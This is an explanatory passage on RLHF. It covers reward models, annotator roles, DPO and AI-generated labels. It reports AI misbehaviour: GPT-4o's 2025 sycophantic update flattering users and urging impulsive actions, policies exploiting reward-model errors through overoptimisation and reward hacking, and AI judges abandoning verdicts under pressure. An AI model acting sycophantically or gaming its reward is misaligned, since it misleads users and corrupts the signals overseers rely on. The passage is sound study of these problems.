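OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval differed from a more careful assessment. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began a full rollback on 28 April.

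Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up shows that a user approved of an answer when she read it. Someone with a burn might click it because the chatbot praised her for staying calm. The click would accurately record her reaction, but not whether the advice was right or the praise was good for her.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. In a slightly earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that human annotators and reward models also favour agreeable answers, at similar rates.

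The tests before release involved the same confusion. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers knew the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave and discourages sycophancy, so they could judge the answers against a standard. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

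The episode is good evidence that momentary approval can favour behaviour that a developer doesn't want, and that many users didn't want once they had lived with the model. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular, because several changes went into the update together and OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment, published no figures that separate their effects. The experts' success also looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, since they were worried mainly about tone and style and their review didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its account lists new evaluations for sycophancy and commits the company to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

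### Giving evaluators more to go on

Hiring evaluators who know the subject helps with some of these problems. A burns nurse, for example, will reject C whatever its tone. But expertise doesn't help an evaluator who sees only a log, and studies that treat the expert's verdict as the correct answer can't measure how much better experts judge than non-experts. The experts hired for the Korean study still disagreed often, and a physician who writes a rubric still has to decide how much weight to give brevity.

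Model assistance has clearer measured benefits when people are looking for mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people without them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. The model's critiques caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model invented fewer problems than the model did alone. Counting the flaws found is therefore not enough to judge a critic, since one that objects to everything would find every flaw but also report many that don't exist.

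Assistance can also help evaluators who can't see all the material. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story that they couldn't read. Two models that could read it argued for different answers and could quote passages, which software checked against the story. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without this help. The result depends on having a text to quote from and one correct answer. In the comparison of A and B on the burn question, a debate could establish that removing rings is good advice, but not how much a hurried reader would want to know it.

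A developer can check for the ways in which evaluators' judgements can be false. One check is to mix in answers with known faults and measure how many of them each evaluator catches and how many sound answers she rejects. The developer has to repeat this check during training with the current policy's answers, as the results of Wen and colleagues show. To test whether a confident tone affects judgements, the developer can rewrite an answer in a firmer tone without changing its claims and see whether evaluators now find it more accurate. To test whether a partial view misleads evaluators, the developer can give a few of them the full record, including the hidden errors and the cited sources, and compare their verdicts with everyone else's.

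Users can write comments as well as give a thumbs up or down. A complaint such as "you didn't say how long" identifies a fault that somebody can check, and it contains information that another evaluator may lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an AI judge usually preferred the rewritten answers that were less likely to have fixed the user's complaint. Asking the user again once she knows how the advice turned out would show whether her approval lasted. If it didn't, the developer would still have to find out whether the answer was wrong, she was unlucky, or she now wanted something else.

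## What a reward model adds to the human data

A reward model's score for a new answer is an estimate based on people's choices between other answers, much as a polling firm can estimate opinion in one town from interviews in others. Such an estimate may be excellent, but it isn't a new human report, because nobody was asked about that answer or in that town.

A reward model has to estimate what annotators would have said about text they never saw, so it can be wrong even if every annotator chose carefully. Because it pools thousands of choices, it can also average out annotators' slips and be right where many of them were wrong.

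### One step of training

For comparisons, the usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer the annotator chose, y_l is the one she rejected, and σ turns the difference between their scores into the Bradley-Terry probability of her choice. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

Suppose a very simple reward model looks at only two features of an answer about burns. It multiplies one weight, u, by 1 if the answer recommends water and by 0 if it recommends butter. It multiplies another weight, v, by the answer's length in units of 50 words, then adds the two results. Both weights start at zero. After each comparison, training changes every weight by

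$$\eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(f_w - f_l\big)$$

where Δ is the current difference in scores, f is the value of the feature in each answer, and η is the step size, here 0.2.

An annotator prefers A (150 words) to B (50 words). Both recommend water, so u stays at zero. A is two units longer, and the model gives it a 50% chance of winning, so v rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. The table shows how the scores change over this comparison and two more, and includes E, a 200-word answer that recommends butter.

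| Answer | After "A over B" | After "B over C" | After "A over E" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (150 words, water) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| B (50 words, water) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C (50 words, butter) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E (200 words, butter) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

After the first comparison, E has the highest score, although nobody has read it and the annotator's choice was sensible. Her choice of A was consistent with a preference for length, which was the only difference the model could detect. Comparing B with C changes how the model scores butter but leaves E on top. E's score falls below A's only when somebody compares the two.

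### What enters besides the labels

Developers build a real reward model from a language model that already represents text in some way, not from a short list of features, so a comparison between two answers also changes the scores of other text that the language model represents similarly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this starting point matters. The study gave ten leading open reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

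The reward models that started from Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those that started from Google's Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten top-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included five relationship words and no achievement words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models. One developer had trained a reward model of each type on the same preference data, and the top-scoring answer was "Love" in one and "Freedom" in the other.

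Models from different developers differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With reward models based on Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. The Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same difference before any preference training, which is good evidence that the reward models inherited it.

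These tests used one-word answers to very open questions, and few comparisons in an ordinary dataset have much bearing on whether love is greater than freedom. The base model probably matters less for the burn question, where annotators' choices provide more guidance. But a policy in training will also produce answers that the comparisons barely cover, and the tendencies inherited from the base model can have more influence on how those are scored.

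The choice of prompts also affects what a reward model learns. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of comparisons. One collection gave better results on safety and keeping to the topic, and the other on factual accuracy. Combining them gave the best average for every base model. A developer who collects only questions about arithmetic unintentionally affects how the reward model scores answers about burns.

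Fitting one score per answer to several annotators' comparisons amounts to a voting rule that nobody chose, as the example with answers X, Y and Z showed. The training method also affects the scores. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within one pass through the data when the team shuffled its comparisons, but Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of their 18 best models had one. Christian and colleagues also examined reward models whose training included a term to preserve the base model's ability to write text. After more than 630,000 comparisons, there was still a large gap between the models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, perhaps because the term also preserved tendencies inherited from the base model.

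### Predicting choices that the model has not seen

People make at least three claims about reward models. They say that a reward model predicts annotators' choices on comparisons held back from training, that it scores unfamiliar answers correctly, or that a developer can safely train a policy against it. Evidence for the first claim is the easiest to collect, and people often present it as if it supported the other two.

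Wu tested how well prediction accuracy reveals damage to the training data. The training data consisted of 160,800 of Anthropic's public comparisons, and Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a randomly selected set share of them. The two reward models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Wu then tested both on the same 8,552 comparisons, whose labels were unchanged.

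One measure was the margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one. Halving it took 16.3% flipped labels in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger. Accuracy hardly moved at first:

| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At 50% the labels contain no information, and accuracy falls to chance.

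The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. Randomly flipped labels, like annotators who choose at random, shrink the score difference between two answers but usually leave the same answer with the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a fault, since halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged. It does weaken the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but a developer could correct this by lowering the penalty. The changed rankings are better evidence of damage. With 10% of labels flipped, the model's favoured answer changed in 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped, it changed in about 20%, though many of those pairs were probably close to begin with. The correlation between length and score also rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, so the model apparently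 relies more on simple features of the text when the labels are less informative.

Reversing preference labels did more harm when the pairs were close. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's favoured answer changed in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the largest margins. This could be worrying because annotators are most likely to err on close pairs, but the experiment reversed all of those pairs, while people who can't tell two answers apart would get about half of them right by guessing.

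### When pooling beats a single annotator

The best defence of reward models is that they can average out annotators' random mistakes. A majority vote among independent annotators tends to do the same, but developers usually have too few votes on any one pair. A reward model can instead pool judgements across similar pairs. For example, an annotator who makes a mistake on a question about burns may get one about scalds right, and the model is trained on both. A model that predicts every annotator imperfectly could therefore judge answers better than any of them.

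Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide some evidence for this. They used a large reward model in place of annotators and trained smaller ones on its choices. In one version, they drew each choice at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the large model's own ranking. The smaller models still improved with more comparisons along the same kind of curve, although the curve fit slightly less well.

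That was close to an ideal case for pooling. The errors were independent and more common on close pairs, and they followed the formula assumed in training. They also didn't lean in the same direction, unlike errors from a shared belief in butter, which more labels would not correct.

Pooling also requires the annotators to answer the same question, and in Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data they answered different ones. And the comparisons have to include the difference that matters. The two-feature model would learn nothing about butter from a million repetitions of "A over B".

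A developer could test the defence by having burns specialists judge a set of answers and checking whether the reward model agrees with them more often than individual annotators do.

### Scoring unfamiliar answers

Testing whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones requires answers whose quality is known independently of the model. Malik and colleagues built such a test from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. In most of the test, a reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing gives 25%. Topics include factual accuracy, maths, safety and precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. One set of questions has several right answers. For example, if the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both above any wrong answer.

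Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on a newer test than on the original RewardBench, a widely used test whose high scores had made them look more dependable than they were. The best model in the reported results averaged 84.1% on the newer test but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

The original test had also become a poor guide to choosing between good models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on it were correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements from about 80 to over 90 on the original test did not reliably carry over to seven newer tests. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the high scores were not fully independent.

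Malik and colleagues checked their test against two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, leaving the policy unchanged. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, the correlation between test score and best-of-N results was 0.87.

The link was much weaker when they trained a policy with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks, and training with nearly any decent reward model brought it to about 60, whether that model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the new test. A top-scoring reward model could also be the wrong one to use. Results fell well below 60 when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even if both lines went back to the same Llama base. They also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed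 from those used to train the policy.

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. Their evidence comes from tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions, so it is less informative about whether a reward model can predict how much detail a user with a burned finger wants. The test also doesn't always rely on human judgement to establish what is true. For factual accuracy, answers were labelled right or wrong when two language models independently gave the same verdict, and the researchers spot-checked the labels.

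### Training against the score

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still be a poor target for optimisation, because optimisation changes how often the policy gives each answer. Suppose the policy gives A 60% of the time, B 39.9% of the time and E, the long answer about butter, 0.1% of the time. The reward model reasonably scores A at 1 and B at 0, but mistakenly scores E at 10. In a test with pairs of the policy's answers, only about one pair in 500 would include E, so the mistake could reduce accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

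RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a known ideal result:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\lambda\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where λ is the strength of optimisation. This is the same form that Zeng and colleagues use for a person who balances reward against a default way of acting. With λ at 1, E's tiny starting share is multiplied by about 22,000, and the trained policy recommends butter at length about 92% of the time. A reward model that was right on nearly every test pair has produced a policy that is wrong on nearly every answer.

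More data of the same kind may not prevent this. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues (2023), who studied rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Their estimate of the reward converges on the truth as comparisons accumulate, but a policy that maximises the estimate can still fail. A pessimistic method, which scores each answer near the low end of the range consistent with the data, succeeds if the comparisons cover the right answers well enough. This method would give E a low score until somebody had compared it with another answer.

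In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

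The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses (this β is not the consistency parameter of the choice model). With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score at a d of 2.5, or about 1,400 answers to choose from, and choosing among more would lower the score. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked much like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this finding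 may depend on their settings.

They also calculated that if the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal spread, both following a bell curve, half of any apparent improvement would be real on average. The gold score would never fall. The fall they observed must come from noise with a different distribution or from another kind of error, such as high scores for unusual answers. Averaging out annotators' slips does not remove that kind of error.

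The experiment's gold standard was itself a model, InstructGPT's reward model. The experiment therefore shows how far the learner diverges from that model, but not how far either diverges from what people want. Wherever the gold model scored an answer higher merely for hedging, the experiment would have counted more hedging as an improvement.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models, and asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain is at most

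$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ_r is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 37%. The formula also gives developers a practical rule, which is to let the policy move further only as fast as the logarithm of the data grows.

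In the experiments, peak gains closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data, which fitted much better than direct proportion. But for the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the finding that gains slow as data grows. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one.

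Over-optimisation persists in newer methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across RLHF, best-of-N sampling and methods without a separate reward model. Collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model slows it, but each round helps less than the one before. Over-optimisation is also easy to miss. Wu used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 answers, and judged the choices with the clean reward model. The model trained on half-flipped labels did no better than picking at random, but its own scores rose steadily because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

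### How a slight bias grows

A reward model can also pass on a real tendency of its annotators, and optimisation then makes it stronger. Suppose a user writes, "Butter is best for a burn, isn't it?" The starting policy agrees 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. Annotators who compare the two kinds of answer choose agreement by 55 to 45, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. The Bradley-Terry score difference is only 0.2. Putting it into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

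| Strength of optimisation (λ) | Share of answers that agree about butter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

As λ grows further, the share approaches 100%. The policy ends up producing the same kind of response almost every time, even though the annotators were almost evenly divided, because it is optimized for high scores rather than for matching the annotators' proportions.

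Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. For any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, the change after optimisation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\ e^{\lambda r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big]}$$

where g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and both terms refer to the starting policy's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high exponential rewards. Under weak optimisation, it is enough to ask whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation the average can mislead. Agreement could spread even though most agreeing answers score badly, if a few of them have extremely high scores.

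Optimisation can amplify a preference for good behaviour in the same way as a preference for bad behaviour. If annotators had chosen the correction by 55 to 45, optimisation would have removed nearly all the agreement. RLHF works so well partly because a weak majority for good answers can produce a policy that gives them reliably. The size of the shift also depends on the starting policy. If that policy almost never agrees about butter, mild optimisation has little to amplify.

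In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above the starting policy's level. Applying the penalty requires recognising agreement with a false belief, so it still depends on a judgement about facts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shifts in annotators' state and proposes an audit to detect them.

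### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If that formula says which policy results from a reward, it also says which reward would have produced a given policy:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

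The constant c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Putting this reward into the usual loss for comparisons makes the constant cancel, and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

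Suppose the policy gave A 30% of the time and B 60% of the time before training, and gives each 45% of the time after. With λ at 1, A's implicit reward is log(1.5) and B's is log(0.75), a difference of 0.69. This difference implies that an annotator would choose A over B about 67% of the time, even though the policy now gives both equally often.

DPO uses the same human evidence and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, but it doesn't train a separate reward model. In the usual pipeline, a reward model scores new answers that the policy writes during training. Basic DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset, so any score it implies for E depends on how training on A and B changes the policy's own network. A developer therefore has no reward model to test before training the policy, but can compute the implicit scores afterwards and check them in the same ways as a reward model's scores.

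An implicit reward can also exist without any human preference behind it. Christian and colleagues applied the formula to two finished models from different companies, treating Llama as if it were Gemma after training on a reward, although neither model had been trained from the other. They weighted the scores to ignore words that neither model would use. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest of more than 85,000 entries. The formula describes a difference between two policies, which is evidence about people only if people's choices caused it.

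### Labels from AI systems

The comparisons may not come from people either. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs of answers from public sources and kept 26 million to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which scored highest in Malik and colleagues' results. People could have checked at most a small part of those pairs.

The work had two stages. In stage 1, a language model described each pair, including what a user would want from the answer and how an annotator should judge it. For some pairs, annotators then checked and edited the description and decided which answer was better. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Other language models, given similar human-labelled examples, labelled more pairs. The reward model learned from the AI labels, while the human labels showed where it was going wrong and which pairs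 to label next. After eight rounds, stage 1 had produced about a million pairs.

Stage 2 involved no people. If the best reward model so far was confident that a pair's existing label was right, the pair stayed in the dataset unchanged. Language models and a second reward model trained only on human-verified data helped decide how to handle the remaining pairs.

Some human information survives in the verified examples, the rules for annotators, the prompts that people wrote and the older human labels in the public data. Liu and colleagues report that removing the human annotation or the strict rules made the results worse. But the 26 million labels derive from a much smaller number of human decisions, so they are not 26 million independent pieces of evidence about what people want. Filtering by agreement with a reward model also tends to keep its mistakes. If the stage 1 model gave answers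 higher scores just for being longer, millions of labels with the same bias would pass the filter with high confidence.

An AI judge predicts human judgement or applies a standard that somebody wrote down. Either can be useful. Language models don't get tired, and they can check an answer about burns against more medical text than most annotators have read. Their errors are a particular problem for pooling, though, because ten thousand verdicts from one model may all repeat the same mistake. Liu and colleagues combined several models for this reason, which helps to the extent that the models' mistakes differ.

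Wu tested how firmly AI judges stick to their verdicts. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. The next message calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer, and asked why. Nine models almost always objected, and the rest accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some seemed to rely on the text of their earlier explanation. When the judges had given only a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, though six models still objected nearly every time.

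In another condition, the message described the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. People might give in quite often too, but Wu did not put human annotators under the same pressure. Ordinary labelling pipelines don't include this kind of pressure, so the result doesn't estimate how many AI labels are wrong. But it suggests that asking an AI judge whether it is sure is a poor way to check its verdict.

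Errors in AI labels can also come from ordinary bugs. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. Developers had been training on the data for months before someone read through it and found the bug.

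## Whether annotators give evidence, apply the designers' policy or cast votes

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the detailed answer about burns, A, while the developer's researchers prefer the short one, B. The researchers could conclude that the 60 misunderstood the job, that users like detail more than expected, or that the majority's preference decides the matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that each conclusion fits a different role for annotators, and that developers rarely make clear which role they have in mind.

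In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge, so designers who disagree with the annotators can overrule them. In the evidence role, annotators report on something independent of the designers, which may be a fact, such as whether butter helps burns, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore such a report without a reason risk making a factual mistake. In the authority role, annotators have a right to decide. Their choice gives the designers a reason to act on it even if they disagree, much as a council's vote binds the councillors who opposed it.

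Coyne accepts that nobody gains authority just by taking an annotation job. To have authority, annotators must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers probably also have to agree to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that the designers choose the questions and the annotators answer to them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them to decide. The comparison only works if the designers don't interfere, and a developer who dislikes the annotators' choices can usually collect new annotations.

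The roles call for different working arrangements:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | Does agreement show quality? | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, with the designers and among annotators | Usually one label per item |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes, among annotators | Usually one label per item |
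| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | No | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | No | By a fair rule, often a majority vote |

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators

The test used to screen annotators for InstructGPT had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers then chose annotators by judgement, with rough cut-offs of 75% agreement and a mark of 6.

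Coyne classifies this as extension, and quotes a statement by Ouyang and colleagues that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. The screening supports that reading, but Ouyang and colleagues list those preferences as one of several influences. They say they also aligned the model to the annotators' preferences and, through the prompts, to what customers found valuable. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

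Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, without screening for agreement. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. When they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two matched only about 63% of the time.

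Coyne treats the annotators in this pipeline as giving evidence, because picking thoughtful writers resembles a test of competence. Their evidence was limited, though, since Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The roughly 20 workers, recruited mainly in the United States, were also too few to represent a community's views.

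One result in the same study supports pooling. The largest reward model, which Anthropic had trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This comes from only about 320 comparisons, but we would expect it if the model had averaged out individual mistakes. For a developer who wanted extension, the model would have been a slightly better stand-in for the researchers than a typical annotator.

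### What an agreement rate means in each role

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement among annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening annotators. Both are good signs when annotators apply the designers' policy. An annotator who differs from the designers is then wrong by definition, and if two annotators disagree, at least one has misjudged what the designers want. When annotators give evidence about facts, agreement is reassuring as long as they reached their answers independently and don't share a false belief. When they give evidence about a community's views, a 60–40 split may be what the developer needed to find out. If annotators cast binding votes, a majority settles the matter even at 51 to 49.

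Screening for agreement can therefore damage the data while appearing to improve it. Suppose 60% of people choose the longer of two answers four times in five, and the other 40% choose the shorter one four times in five. Two people picked at random will agree about 51% of the time. Researchers who prefer short answers then hire only people who match their choices on at least 15 of 20 test pairs. About 80% of those who favour short answers pass, and almost nobody else does. Agreement between annotators rises to 68%, but the share of choices favouring the shorter answer also rises, from 44% to 80%. That is the right result for extension, but it would badly mislead anyone trying to measure what the public wants.

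Even when annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, the researchers may not share a single judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators were about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to each other. On part of the training data, taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This helps if the aim is to copy the researchers, but it discards the minority's choices, which a study of community views would need.

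Ouyang and colleagues screened InstructGPT's training annotators for agreement with the researchers, but this did not produce a more unanimous group. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for unscreened annotators hired from the same companies. The researchers also split the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from, which suggests that the annotators were fairly interchangeable. But of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree, so we can infer little from these results about people unlike them.

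High agreement also can't show that annotators are judging the right thing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used about 100 of the researchers' own comparisons as examples, and it warns against evaluating a model with the people whose choices trained it. A good result would show that the model fits those people's judgements, but not that the judgements capture what the researchers care about.

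### Whether mixing roles defeats the purpose

Coyne argues that a pipeline which gives annotators two roles at once usually undermines itself, because each role has its own test of a good answer and arrangements that help annotators pass one test make them worse at another. For example, a developer might want labels that reflect community standards but remove every annotator who disagrees with the designers. Coyne also assumes that training combines the resulting labels, so the reward model learns a jumble of company policy, fact and personal decision.

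The roles have different tests, but these often give the same result. Designers, nurses and most of the public would prefer A to an answer that insults the user, so the annotator's role makes no difference to that comparison. Mixing the roles does damage when the tests give different results, as they may when annotators compare A and B. Coyne says in one place that a pipeline that mixes designer preferences with objective facts achieves neither goal unless the two overlap perfectly, and in another that conflicting features undermine a pipeline's goals without totally negating them. The argument supports only the second, weaker claim.

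The claim about conflicting arrangements is most convincing for extension and authority. If designers select, train and overrule annotators to get the answers they want, the annotators lack the independence that authority requires. But Coyne allows two exceptions. Evidence and extension can go together when designers want the model to follow medical facts or community standards, because an annotator who tracks those things also extends the designers' judgement. Evidence and authority can also go together, as in a jury, whose verdict may bind us because juries tend to find the truth and also because jurors are chosen at random.

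*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes another arrangement that serves two purposes. A developer could choose annotators from the people whom a harm would affect most, both because this is fairer and because these people often know most about the harm.

The exception for designers who want to follow an outside standard may cover more than Coyne allows. Coyne regards InstructGPT's screening question about cultural groups as a departure from extension that no workable mixture explains. But Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted annotators sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. If that was the designers' own aim, the question fits the extension role. Designers could claim afterwards that they wanted whatever their annotators happened to measure, so this defence is convincing only if they state the aim before collecting the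 data.

Combining the labels is the easiest problem to avoid. A developer who records which question each annotator answered can train a separate model for each question. Coyne recommends doing this from the start and choosing the annotators' role separately for each quality. Annotators would give evidence about medical doses and community standards of offensiveness, extend the company's taste in tone, and have authority over how a chatbot handles political controversy. This leaves open how much each quality should count when an accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests that the weighting could also be assigned to one of the three roles.

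Roles can also be combined safely if they belong to different stages. In Constitutional AI, designers write principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Coyne considers this coherent because the principles express the designers' preferences, while the model supplies evidence about what the words mean and how they apply. Coyne thinks ordinary RLHF is different because instructions such as "avoid harm" aren't detailed enough to express the designers' preferences. Yet InstructGPT's final evaluation instructions specified when a much more helpful answer could outweigh a slight loss of truthfulness, and ruled this out for fields such as medical and legal advice. An annotator who follows rules that detailed does much the same job as the language model in Constitutional AI.

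Coyne's practical warnings are more convincing than the general argument. An annotator who is told only to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers may not know whether to apply company policy, her own views or her community's. This uncertainty may explain some of the low agreement in RLHF data, though nobody appears to have tested that. A company could also claim that the public chose its chatbot's behaviour, even though its own researchers had selected and corrected the annotators. That claim would seem to shift responsibility for any harm to people who had little control.

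### Which inputs can fill which role

Coyne classifies whole pipelines and focuses on rankings, so applying the roles to each input separately is an inference from the paper's definitions.

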